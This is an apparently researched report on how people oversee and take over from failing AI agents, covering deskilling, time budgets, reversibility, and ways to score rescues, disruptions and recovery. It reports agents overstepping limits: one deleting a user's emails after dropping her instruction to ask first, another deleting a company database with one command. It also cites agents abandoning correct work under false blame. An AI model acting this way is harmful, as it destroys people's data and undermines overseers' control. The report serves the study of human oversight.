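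The Norwegian trial could still have missed a modest decline. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times their odds at the start (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but overlaps the upper part of the Polish interval (0.53 to 0.89). Also, three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

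Other studies of colonoscopy are more reassuring, although their designs are weak. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection rates held up after AI was introduced. A journal commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found that the Polish study was the only direct evidence of what happens to clinicians' performance without AI, and treats it as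 an early signal.

### Has anyone tested a takeover from a failing agent?

A brief search found no controlled study that scores how well people take over from a failing agent partway through a task. The experiments above leave out the hardest part, which is working out what an agent did wrong, undoing it and finishing the job. The people who checked finished answers had nothing to repair, and the developers who continued someone's code started from a version that worked. The people who lost their assistant moved on to new problems, and the doctors started each examination from the beginning.

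The first Magentic-UI study comes closest to measuring how well people take over from AI agents. Participants could take over the browser while the agent was working, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts at the three set tasks ended incorrectly. But the published results do not separate the attempts in which people took over from those in which they didn't, and the study had no comparison with the agent working alone.

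Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite earlier studies of Magentic-UI and two similar systems, Cocoa and CowPilot, which found that agents do better with a person involved than on their own. This is good evidence for keeping a person available, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a takeover. In Magentic-UI, for example, a person can also help by editing the plan or answering the agent's questions. An average over all tasks also includes many in which the agent was doing fine.

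In other recent studies, people answered questions about failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants read short descriptions of five types of agent failure. Those who had not experienced a failure of that type described how they would recover and continue their work. Their answers show what they intend to do, which may differ from what they manage under time pressure with a half-finished task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students used a live agent, OpenClaw, on five tasks with realistic but invented documents, such as tuition statements and internship offers. After each task, they rated the agent on seven scales and described its most confusing or risky aspect. Such ratings can show where people felt unsure, but they can't replace checking the work, because Grunde-McLaughlin's participants were more confident with the new display even when they were wrong.

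## Which parts of the driving approach carry over to software tasks, and which do not?

No experiment has yet scored how well people take over from a failing agent, so driving research is the closest source of a method. Much of its findings about people also apply to software. Its way of measuring time often doesn't, because most software, unlike a moving car, can wait while a person thinks.

### What drivers and agent users have in common

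People who use agents fall out of the loop, and they watch individual steps less as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Across other products built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

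With software agents, as with automated driving, trust builds up during a period without trouble. Summer Yue, the Meta employee whose agent deleted her emails, had tried the same set-up on a practice inbox for weeks without trouble (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). In the real inbox, the agent lost her instruction to ask before acting. Victor's drivers had likewise seen half an hour of faultless driving before they hit the object in the road.

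In software too, the first action can be a reflex. Typing a question to the agent is a natural first response, but like putting a hand on the wheel, it does nothing about the hazard. In a screenshot of Yue's chat that Willison (2026) reproduced, she asks the agent what is going on while it continues to run commands.

Requests can also come too late. An agent that reports a problem with an email only after sending it leaves a time budget of zero. An early warning doesn't help either if nobody recognises it as a request. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American brokerage Knight Capital more than $460 million. According to the US stock market regulator's account of the case, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013), an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight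 had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so they missed the chance to prevent the loss before trading began.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. They say somebody has to watch an agent while it works, because testing beforehand can't cover everything a flexible system might do, and checking the final output misses some errors. Watching well takes sustained attention, knowledge of the task and an up-to-date understanding of what the agent has done. But people who hand over their work practise it less, and people who have to approve one request after another stop reading the requests. As agents improve, their failures become rarer and people are less prepared for them. Bainbridge made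 the same argument about process plants, but here it applies to people who are both the agent's supervisor and its customer.

Mitchell and colleagues propose, but do not measure, a mechanism that process plants didn't have. Developers train AI models partly on people's reactions. If tired people approve plans because they are fluent and easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing more such plans, which would weaken oversight further.

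The evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. Several studies, including the survey by Wu and colleagues, have found people approving actions without looking closely. Loss of skill is less certain, because much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people using AI to write or think, not people overseeing agents, and the experiments on problem solving and colonoscopy gave mixed results.

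One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a document to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that people have to follow as they happen. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's data support the objection better than the search engine comparison does. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), and experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching for trouble.

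There are other explanations, though. Experienced users may set longer tasks, which give them more chances to interrupt, and people who supervised badly may have stopped using the product. An interruption rate also can't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. The data are evidence against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention, but they don't show whether these users get worse at diagnosing and repairing the problems they find.

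Better tools might help, and Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. But explanations can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too much, as the checklist in the Magentic-UI experiment may have done. Displays can't prevent fatigue from a long day of approvals, so Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotating staff between tasks and regular practice without AI.

One objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody needs to oversee them, but Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has demonstrated this. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that if agents fail rarely enough, overseers whose skills have declined will miss few failures. But the remaining failures would tend to be unusual ones, which people out of practice handle worst. The damage would then depend on whether anyone could still stop or reverse what the agent was doing.

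### What sets the time budget

Herrmann separates two kinds of automated work. In continuous control, such as parking a car, a person doing the job by hand reassesses the situation every 100 to 500 milliseconds. In case-by-case decisions, such as whether a warehouse should reorder a product, someone can review the order and change the quantity before it goes out. Most agent work is closer to the second kind, since a half-written file stays as it is until someone comes back to it.

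For an agent, the time budget is usually the time left before its next harmful action that nobody can reverse. Suppose an agent is clearing out a shared folder and will empty the recycle bin after 40 more steps, at 6 seconds a step. The person supervising it has 4 minutes to step in if she lets it run, and as long as she likes if she pauses it. If she looks up when the agent is one step away from emptying the bin, she has 6 seconds.

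A person taking over from a software agent probably doesn't know how many steps are left before a deletion. The drivers in Louw's study could see the car ahead getting closer, but an upcoming deletion looks like any other line in a log.

Pausing the agent gives a person more time to take over only if the harm depends on the agent continuing to run. In the invoice example, the accounts system pays at 4:00 whether or not the agent is running.

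Software designers can lengthen the time budget far more than people can shorten their reaction times. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds with a single command, and the company had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway, which hosted the database, already delayed deletions made on its website by 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted data at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for that interface, which raised the time budget for the agent's command from roughly zero to two days. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes Railway's approach as making "the destructive thing slow" and "the recoverable thing fast".

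Few agent actions seem to be irreversible. In a sample of 998,481 agent actions, Anthropic's model classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these occurred at random, a run of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would leave many runs with none.

Agents can do more damage than that. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale of how far their effects can be undone. They put 115 (21.5%) at the worst level, which includes any tool for sending content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts, and when Sufi re-rated a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched. Most of the others moved to a worse level.

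Much of the disagreement concerned what counts as undoing something. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact restoration:

- someone has a full record of the earlier state
- whoever took the action can put that state back without another person's help
- nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it

The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition. Railway did recover the data, but PocketOS could not have done so alone.

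Some actions fall between reversible and irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls an action compensable if it can't be undone exactly but can be made up for, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken email or paying a fee to cancel a ticket. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, counts only 27 of 435 works with any way to roll back a bad decision. Ways to undo outside effects such as payments are even rarer.

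### Differences that remain after a pause

Pausing a software task gives people time to take over, and they need more of it than drivers do. A driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but the state of an agent's task may be scattered across files, logs and accounts. Even a skilled person may need minutes before they can act sensibly, so a threshold of a few seconds would be of little use as a measure.

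Errors can also stay hidden for much longer in software than on the road, which makes it hard to decide when to start timing the response. In 2005, a change to Knight's software broke an old function that the firm no longer used. In late July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers, which left the old function in place there. The warning emails began at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, and the flood of wrong orders started when the market opened. Knight stopped the orders 45 minutes after the market opened, which was more than two hours after the first warning email, several days after the faulty installation and seven years after the original change.

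The right result may also change during the task. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). But in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. None of these last three reasons implies that the agent made a mistake. Two competent people can also disagree about whether a report is good.

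When the goal changes, the agent's earlier actions limit how well it can meet the new one. Zhai and colleagues propose returning to the point just before the first action that conflicts with the new instruction and cannot be exactly undone. Where it can, the agent makes up for what it did after that point, then continues from there. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks such as arranging travel, this produced results about as good as starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. The benchmark supplied the changed instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could find the right point to return to. If the conflicting action is irreversible, no method can fully satisfy the new instruction.

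In takeover tests, driving researchers usually assume that the car has reached its limit and that the driver can do better. With software agents, the person may do worse than the agent. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models and the staff's habits were both changing, so this doesn't show that stepping in less caused the improvement, but it is a reason not to assume that a takeover helps.

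### Can the task be paused, and can its actions be undone?

The answers to these two questions mostly determine how much speed matters. A task counts as pausable here only if nothing gets worse while the person thinks, so pausing it may require stopping other systems as well as the agent. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Someone can undo its actions | Nobody can undo its actions |
|---|---|---|
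| **Someone can pause the task** | Drafting a report | Sending letters to 500 customers, one at a time |
| **Nobody can pause the task** | Updating a live website | A live payment run |

Latency hardly matters for the draft report, though a slow response wastes some of the agent's work and can be a problem near a deadline. Otherwise, a person who reads the whole draft before stepping in may do better than one who interrupts at the first weak paragraph, because she can correct everything at once and may find that a later section addresses her concern.

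With the letters, latency matters only until the agent stops. If the letters quote the wrong price and one goes out every 30 seconds, a person who takes two minutes to pause the agent lets four more go out. Once it is paused, she can spend the afternoon checking the rest. She can only send a correction to people who have already received a letter.

Yue's task could in principle be paused, but she had no working way to pause it from her phone, so she was in the same position as someone whose task can't be paused. Her emails may have been easier to recover than the incident record suggests, because the agent's commands in the screenshot refer to moving mail to the trash, and many email services let users restore messages from there for a while.

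Suppose the agent publishes a new version of the live website and the search box stops working. Visitors keep arriving, so the fault affects more people every minute. Restoring the previous version is quick, and she can publish the new one again if it turns out not to be the cause. It is therefore reasonable for her to restore the previous version first and diagnose the problem later.

Delay can also make an action harder to undo. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text exactly but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved.

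The live payment run is the closest to driving. If the bank takes a payment from the list every 10 seconds and nobody can halt or recall them, six more go through during each minute of delay. The person taking over can correct only the entries the run hasn't reached. She has to be both fast and accurate, because a hasty change to a correct entry also becomes permanent once the bank takes the payment.

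Knight's staff faced a similar situation, and the firm lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the orders continued. While searching for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began to malfunction too, because the old function was still on them. Staff could have disconnected the system, and the SEC criticised Knight for giving them no clear guidance on when to do that. Disconnecting would have stopped new orders, though Knight would still have held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares. It would probably have been better to contain the damage first with a crude, fast action and then diagnose the problem more slowly.

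### When waiting is good performance

Nuclear regulators have long held that designers must give operators time to think. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says automatic systems should keep a facility safe for about 30 minutes before anyone needs to act. It quotes a European standard, which says control room staff need time to understand the situation and choose the right actions. An international standard requires designers to consider how operators might make an accident worse by misdiagnosing it.

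The rule still lets operators start safety systems earlier, but the design should prevent them from cancelling a correct automatic safety action. The 30-minute figure comes from power reactors, which are complex and can fail in many ways, and ONR accepts that simpler facilities may justify a different approach. The rule gives no figure for AI agents, but its reasoning applies to them. If the system is holding a safe state, acting in the first minute gains little and risks a wrong diagnosis.

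Deliberate delay is good performance while the agent stays paused, or when its work is reversible and the person is using the time to find out what happened. Letting a running agent finish can also be right, for example when the person fears, as a developer in Kumar's study did, that interrupting it would break something. The same delay is poor performance if the person hasn't noticed the problem. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by elapsed time, but they might be able to by recording which files and log entries the person opened.

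The invoice clerk could have taken longer before closing the task. She had half an hour of her time budget left, enough to spend about 30 seconds on each of the other 59 invoices the agent had entered since the layout changed.

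## How can one tell whether a takeover improved the result?

Even if the invoice clerk had used her spare half hour to check every entry, and the company had paid all 200 invoices correctly, that wouldn't show that her takeover helped, because the agent might have caught its own mistake. The effect of her takeover is the difference between the actual result and the no-takeover baseline, which is how the agent would have done without her.

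A bad result is just as hard to interpret. In the original example, the clerk fixed one entry and left 39 wrong. If the agent had kept misreading currencies at the same rate, about 80 entries would have been wrong, so her poor takeover would still have cut the number of wrong entries by about half.

### How often agents recover on their own

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReInBench, a dataset built from 1,259 recorded runs of agents working on websites, documents and spreadsheets. Of the 1,403 errors identified in these runs, the agents resolved 725 (52%) without help. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake a step later and reopened the airline's site to continue its search.

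To judge recovery, two AI models independently marked the errors and wrote down what the record would have to show for each error to count as resolved. The agent counted as recovered at the first step that met this criterion. Three researchers then checked every annotation and reviewed the whole run when the models had disagreed. They could see the models' labels, which may have influenced them. An agent could recover from an error without noticing it, and in 172 of the 725 cases the record contained no sign that it had noticed.

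Most recoveries were fast, with a median of two steps in desktop and browser tasks and three in a separate set of web tasks, though the slowest took 78. A person who fixed every error as soon as it appeared would therefore seem to have a perfect record, even though the agent would have resolved about half of the errors without help. The person would also find it hard to tell which half. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor on what was visible when each error occurred, and it caught between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent would not resolve, depending on the agent's model.

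Agents often fail a task even after resolving every error in it. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they resolved every error, 18.0% of those in which they resolved only some, and 20.6% of those in which they resolved none. Easy tasks probably explain part of this pattern. Even so, the baseline for judging a takeover has to be the final result rather than whether one error was resolved.

Baselines also go out of date, so a takeover that was worthwhile with one model may be a waste of time with its successor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 45.6% of its errors in the desktop and browser tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 65.9%.

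### Rescues and disruptions

A takeover can improve the outcome or make it worse. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by how each one ends when the agent works alone and when something intervenes.

| | Fails with the intervention | Succeeds with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent fails alone** | Still a failure | Rescue |
| **Agent succeeds alone** | Disruption | Still a success |

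Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails when working alone. The rescue rate *r* is the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes. The disruption rate *d* is the share of the agent's successes that the intervention turns into failures.

Out of *N* tasks, the agent alone would fail *pN*, and the intervention rescues *r* of these, which adds *p·r·N* successes. The agent alone would succeed on (1 − *p*)*N*, and the intervention ruins *d* of these, which removes (1 − *p*)·*d·N* successes. The remaining tasks end as they would have anyway. Dividing by *N* gives:

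change in success rate = *p·r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

For example, suppose an agent working alone would fail 40 of 100 tasks, and a person who steps in rescues half of those but ruins a fifth of the 60 the agent would have completed. She rescues 20 tasks and ruins 12, so the success rate rises by 0.08, from 0.60 to 0.68.

The intervention breaks even when *p·r* = (1 − *p*)·*d*, or *p* = *d* / (*r* + *d*). Here that is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. If the same person supervises a better agent that fails only 25% of the time, she gains 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and loses 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so the success rate falls from 75% to 72.5%. Someone who saw only the final 72.5% might conclude that she was doing well.

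Supervision that helps a weak agent can therefore harm a strong one, even if the supervisor is equally skilled and careful with both. In practice, *r* and *d* would probably change too. A better agent's remaining failures may be harder to fix, which would lower *r* and raise the break-even point further.

### What happened when software intervened

In the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, the interventions came from software. At each step, a small AI model, the critic, estimated the chance that the run would fail. It rated a step from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. When the estimated chance of failure passed 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

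The table shows how often each agent succeeded alone and, in brackets, how many percentage points its success rate changed with the best of four versions of the intervention. HotPotQA contains questions that require several facts, GAIA contains general assistant tasks, and ALFWorld contains simulated household chores.

| Agent's model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% (−2.3) | 18.9% (−4.4) | 5.8% (+2.8) |
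| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% (0.0) | 34.4% (−3.3) | 14.7% (+1.1) |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% (−25.5) | 46.7% (−30.0) | 16.1% (+0.5) |

The interventions helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents failed at least 83% of the time. The largest gain, 2.8 points, was statistically significant (p = .014), but the experiment could reliably detect only gains of 4 points or more. The table also makes the interventions look more effective than they were, because it shows the best version in each case.

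In one batch of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly on its own. The interventions corrected 7 of its 42 failures (17%) but turned 11 of its 58 successes into failures (19%), a net loss of 4 correct answers. At those rates, the interventions would break even if the agent failed about 53% of the time on its own.

Many disruptions began when the critic interrupted an agent that already had the right answer. In one case, the agent was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2* and had the right answer immediately. The critic intervened, so the agent started searching, which triggered more interventions, and after 18 steps it had used up its allowance without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

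Better timing would not have helped much. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of HotPotQA questions correctly with no interventions, 51% when the critic chose when to intervene, and 49% when equally frequent interventions came at random steps. Vasudev and colleagues also estimated that if the software intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would rise by only 4.0 to 7.7 points. This would avoid disrupting runs that were going to succeed, but a retry or a generic warning seldom fixes a failing run.

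Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA list 66 rescues and 31 disruptions for Qwen-3-8B, which implies a net gain, but the model's performance fell on both benchmarks. The results in the table are safer to rely on than the pooled rates.

More specific guidance can do better. With *HiSentinel*, the monitor for coding agents in *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), the number of tasks solved rose from 15 to 22 out of 50. The monitor rescued eight tasks that would otherwise have failed and disrupted one that would have succeeded. A rival monitor intervened slightly more often, but rescued one task and disrupted six. The study also rated each intervention using only what was known before it, because an agent can succeed by luck after bad advice. By that standard, 45% of the 242 interventions were beneficial and 11% were harmful.

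Applying the formula to people extends this work. The formula is an accounting identity and holds for any intervention, but the measured rates come from interventions by software, after which the agent did all the work. A person who takes over may know things the agent doesn't, and can finish the job herself.

She can also choose which runs to take over, which changes *p*. Suppose an agent fails 25% of its runs overall but would fail 70% of the runs she takes over, because she notices when it is in trouble. If, as before, she rescues half of the runs that would have failed and disrupts a fifth of those that would have succeeded, the success rate in the runs she takes over rises by 0.35 − 0.06 = 0.29. Counting only those runs would leave out the failures she never noticed, so a score for supervision has to include all the runs.

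### Estimating the no-takeover baseline

Nobody can observe the same run both with and without a takeover. Comparing runs in which people took over with runs in which they didn't would be misleading. *Q-OIL* (2026), which analyses real human interventions, found that people tend to take over after progress has stalled or gone backwards. The runs with takeovers were therefore already going worse than the others, so even good takeovers would look harmful.

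One way is to save the state of the task and continue from it twice. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, with an agent on ALFWorld's household tasks. At a set point in each run, they showed the agent either the current state of the room or an outdated one. One copy of the run then continued unchanged, while in the other the software made the agent look again.

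| What the agent had seen | Rescues | Disruptions | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated information | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |
| Correct information | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |

Each row covers the same 106 tasks, and neither average differs reliably from zero. With outdated information, more than a third of the outcomes that changed got worse, which the average gain of 6.6 points does not show.

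Xiao and colleagues also tried a version in which the software looked again but hid what it saw from the agent. This version still rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full version rescued in that test. Much of the benefit therefore came from something other than the new information, perhaps just the interruption. An agent might likewise do better after a person's takeover only because it stopped and started again.

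*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this with a "paired placebo". Its agents handled refunds, recalls and stock for an invented online shop. For each failed run, another model picked one step and proposed a different action. The software restored the state before that step, carried out the new action, and let the agent finish five times. Then it did the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

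In one failed run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Several models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five replays, compared with one of five when it repeated its own email, a gain of 80 percentage points. Another model changed the size of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five replays, compared with three successes in five with its original refund, so this change scored −60.

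Across the failed runs, replaying the agent's own action from a random step led to success 27.7% of the time, so one failure is weak evidence that the agent would have failed again. Similarly, *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tested which intervention worked best at 725 points in agents' runs, and when it repeated the test three times, the best choice changed at 345 of them. Even if the agent succeeds in three of five replays from a single handover point, its true success rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Averaging over many handover points gives a firmer answer for the group, but not for any one person's takeover.

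Replay also requires restoring everything the agent touched, which is feasible in a simulated shop but usually not in a real one, where customers have already read the emails. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) avoids replay by assigning reviews at random. Each time a customer-service agent proposed a tool call, such as looking up an order or cancelling it, the software in effect tossed a coin to decide whether a stronger model would review it. The stronger model could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Calls that weren't reviewed went ahead. Because chance decided which calls were reviewed, a difference in how the tasks ended reflects the review and not how difficult the situation was.

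The effect of review depended on what the agent was doing. For an agent built on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only read data made almost no difference on average, but reviewing those that fetched account details helped. For an agent built on GPT-5 nano that worked on a simulated phone, reviewing calls about time and calculation raised the score by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8), while reviewing only those that built a timestamp from a date raised it by 6.9 (1.2 to 12.6). Sawarni and colleagues did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons, and with 49 groups of calls in the phone test, a few would look important by luck. Their agents were also small and their reviewer was a model, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about human supervisors.

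They also separate the effect of a single review from the gain from a policy, such as reviewing every cancellation. The two can differ because a review changes what the agent does next, which affects the calls that come up later. Similarly, the benefit of one takeover does not show how much a habit of taking over would help.

Randomly assigning runs to have a takeover or not shows the net change in success, but not how many tasks the takeovers rescued or disrupted, because each run is observed under only one condition. If success rises from 60% to 68%, takeovers may have rescued 8 tasks in 100 and disrupted none, or rescued 40 and disrupted 32. Distinguishing these cases requires branching runs from the same state, with a takeover in one branch and none in the other.

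### When the correction is wrong

A person can ruin good work just by telling the agent that it made a mistake. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which the agent's work was correct, but a later message or file blamed it for a problem it hadn't caused. The workspace contained evidence supporting the work, but the agent couldn't access the facts that would have settled the question. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for those facts.

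In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed an approved security certificate for a website fault. An agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate's settings would cut off secure access to the site, then removed them. Mao and colleagues measured the harm by replaying 60 secure connections, all of which worked before the change and failed after it. Across all tasks, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7.

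Stronger models damaged their own work less often, but when they did, they had often already found the evidence that they were right. Claude Opus 5 damaged its work in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those runs it had first cited evidence that the work was correct. In tests with two models, a written rule requiring agents to have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut the share of damaged runs from 41.9% to 13.2%.

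These percentages are not disruption rates for ordinary supervision, because every accusation was false and Mao and colleagues designed the tasks so that the agent couldn't disprove it. Real supervisors are often right, and an agent that never deferred would be worse. Still, the results suggest that the disruption rate depends on both the supervisor's judgement and how readily the agent defers. If the clerk wrongly told the agent that it had also misread the first 80 invoices, the agent might well change its correct readings.

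### Scoring the invoice repair

Counting rescues and disruptions works well when a task either succeeds or fails. The invoice job can be partly right, so it needs a finer score. Suppose the clerk looks up a few minutes earlier, when the agent has entered 125 invoices and 30 of the entries are wrong. She takes over, makes repairs and enters the other 75 invoices correctly. At 4:00, 9 entries are wrong.

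Nobody could have got that number to zero. Two invoices don't state a currency, and the suppliers won't reply before the payments go out. The best feasible repair would therefore have left 2 wrong entries. The score is the improvement she made divided by the improvement that was possible:

(30 − 9) / (30 − 2) = 21 / 28 = 0.75

A score of 1 means she did as well as anyone could have, 0 means she left as many errors as she found, and a negative score means she left more.

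Of the 9 wrong entries, 6 are left over from the original 30, including the 2 that nobody could fix. The other 3 were right before she changed them. A clerk who fixed 21 entries and broke none would also score 0.75, so the broken entries need to be counted separately. They are small disruptions, in which some suppliers got the wrong amount only because she stepped in. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly asks raters to consider whether a repair caused new harm, separately from whether it succeeded.

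Comparing people's results with the best feasible repair avoids blaming them for what the situation made unavoidable, as the planner's path did in Doubek's driving experiment. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) suggests a way to find that repair. In its household tasks, an expert planner takes over from the saved state and works until it solves the task or runs out of steps. If even the expert fails, an earlier irreversible action may have made success impossible. For the invoices, several experienced bookkeepers could each start from a copy of the same handover point, and the best of their results could be the reference.

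As with the planner, the score depends on the reference. If the best bookkeeper had left 5 entries wrong, the clerk's net improvement of 21 entries would have earned her 0.84. The reference is also unfair if the bookkeepers know where the misreading began, because the clerk had to find that out. The score is unreliable when little can be fixed. If the best repair could correct only one entry, that entry would move the score from 0 to 1, and if it could correct none, the score would be undefined.

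Counting entries gives every error the same weight, although one wrong entry for €400,000 could cost more than the other eight together. Weighting each entry by the amount the company mispaid would fix this, but a careless clerk would look good if her mistakes happened to fall on small invoices. Reporting both figures is safer.

The score also gives no credit for stepping in early. A clerk who takes over when 3 entries are wrong, all of them fixable, and corrects none scores 0, while one who lets 30 wrong entries accumulate and ends with 9 scores 0.75, even though the first clerk's company makes 3 wrong payments and the second's makes 9. The same problem arose with Louw's drivers, and the solution is again to score lateness separately. The time at which each entry was repaired can also matter, if someone uses the wrong figures before then.

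Most importantly, the score compares the clerk's result with the state of the work at handover, not with what the agent would have produced alone. If the agent had kept misreading two invoices in three, it would have made about 50 more errors and ended with 80, so the takeover prevented 71 wrong payments. If it had instead run a final check and corrected everything except the 2 unclear invoices, the takeover caused 7 wrong payments. The clerk scores 0.75 in both cases, so her score has to appear beside the results of several runs in which the agent continued alone.

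## How can recovery after a takeover be measured?

The outcome score compares the invoices when the clerk takes over with the invoices when she finishes, and leaves out everything in between. Two clerks could both score 0.75 although one needed ten minutes and the other a whole afternoon. To find out which stages took longest, a researcher has to time each stage of the recovery separately, as driving researchers did when they timed how soon drivers looked at the road, put their hands on the wheel and glanced at the mirror.

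### The stages of a recovery

Suppose the agent meets the new invoice layout at 10:00 on another morning. This time, a check in the accounts system shows at 10:06 that one supplier's total doesn't match, and the clerk gets an alert.

| Time | What happens | Minutes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent records a euro amount as dollars | – |
| 10:06 | The clerk gets the alert | 6 |
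| 10:07 | She pauses the agent | 1 |
| 10:19 | She works out that the currency column has moved | 12 |
| 10:24 | She "corrects" an entry that was already right, which is the last new error | 5 |
| 10:41 | She finishes repairing the wrong entries | 17 |
| 10:50 | She is entering new invoices at her normal pace | 9 |

The alert serves as a takeover request, and pausing the agent is her first deliberate action, so her takeover time is 1 minute. The repair is finished 35 minutes after the alert, and she is back to normal after 44 minutes. A test that ended when she paused the agent at 10:07 would cover only about 2% of those 44 minutes.

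The last new error has its own row because a quick first action doesn't always stop the damage. A colleague who paused the agent in the same minute but misjudged the cause might still be adding errors at 10:40. Knight Capital's staff made a similar mistake.

The stages won't always come in this order. For example, someone who restores the previous version of a broken website repairs the damage first and finds the cause later, if at all.

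Some of these times are also much easier to record than others. The software logs when she paused the agent and when she changed each entry, and a researcher who knows the correct entries can work out when the last wrong one disappeared. Nobody can tell at 10:24 that no more new errors will follow, so the researcher has to keep watching well past then. The software can't record when she found the cause. She could announce it, or the researcher could use the time of the first repair that makes sense only if she knew the cause, which would be a little late. "Normal pace" also needs a definition, because the clerk recovers at 10:50 if it means her own speed on an ordinary morning, but may never recover while she works by hand if it means the agent's two invoices a minute.

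Six minutes from error to alert is probably optimistic. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which examines silent failures in one agent system in everyday use, reports that detecting them took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing them. At that ratio, a failure that takes 35 minutes to repair would first go undetected for about six hours to two and a half days. People found about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output. These are rough figures from a single system, but they suggest that the longest stage of a silent failure is often the one before anyone takes over.

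### Starting again after an interruption

The clerk was answering email when the alert arrived, so she had to switch tasks. Psychologists have long studied such switches, mostly with short laboratory tasks, and they measure how long people take to restart separately from the errors they then make.

In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton measured the resumption lag, the time from the end of an interruption to the person's first action on the original task. They had 96 students play a game of supplying tanks with fuel and ammunition, and interrupted them about every two minutes with a radar-screen task that lasted 30 to 45 seconds. The first click after an interruption took 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 1.9 seconds between clicks at other times. Like takeover time, the resumption lag measures only how soon the person starts.

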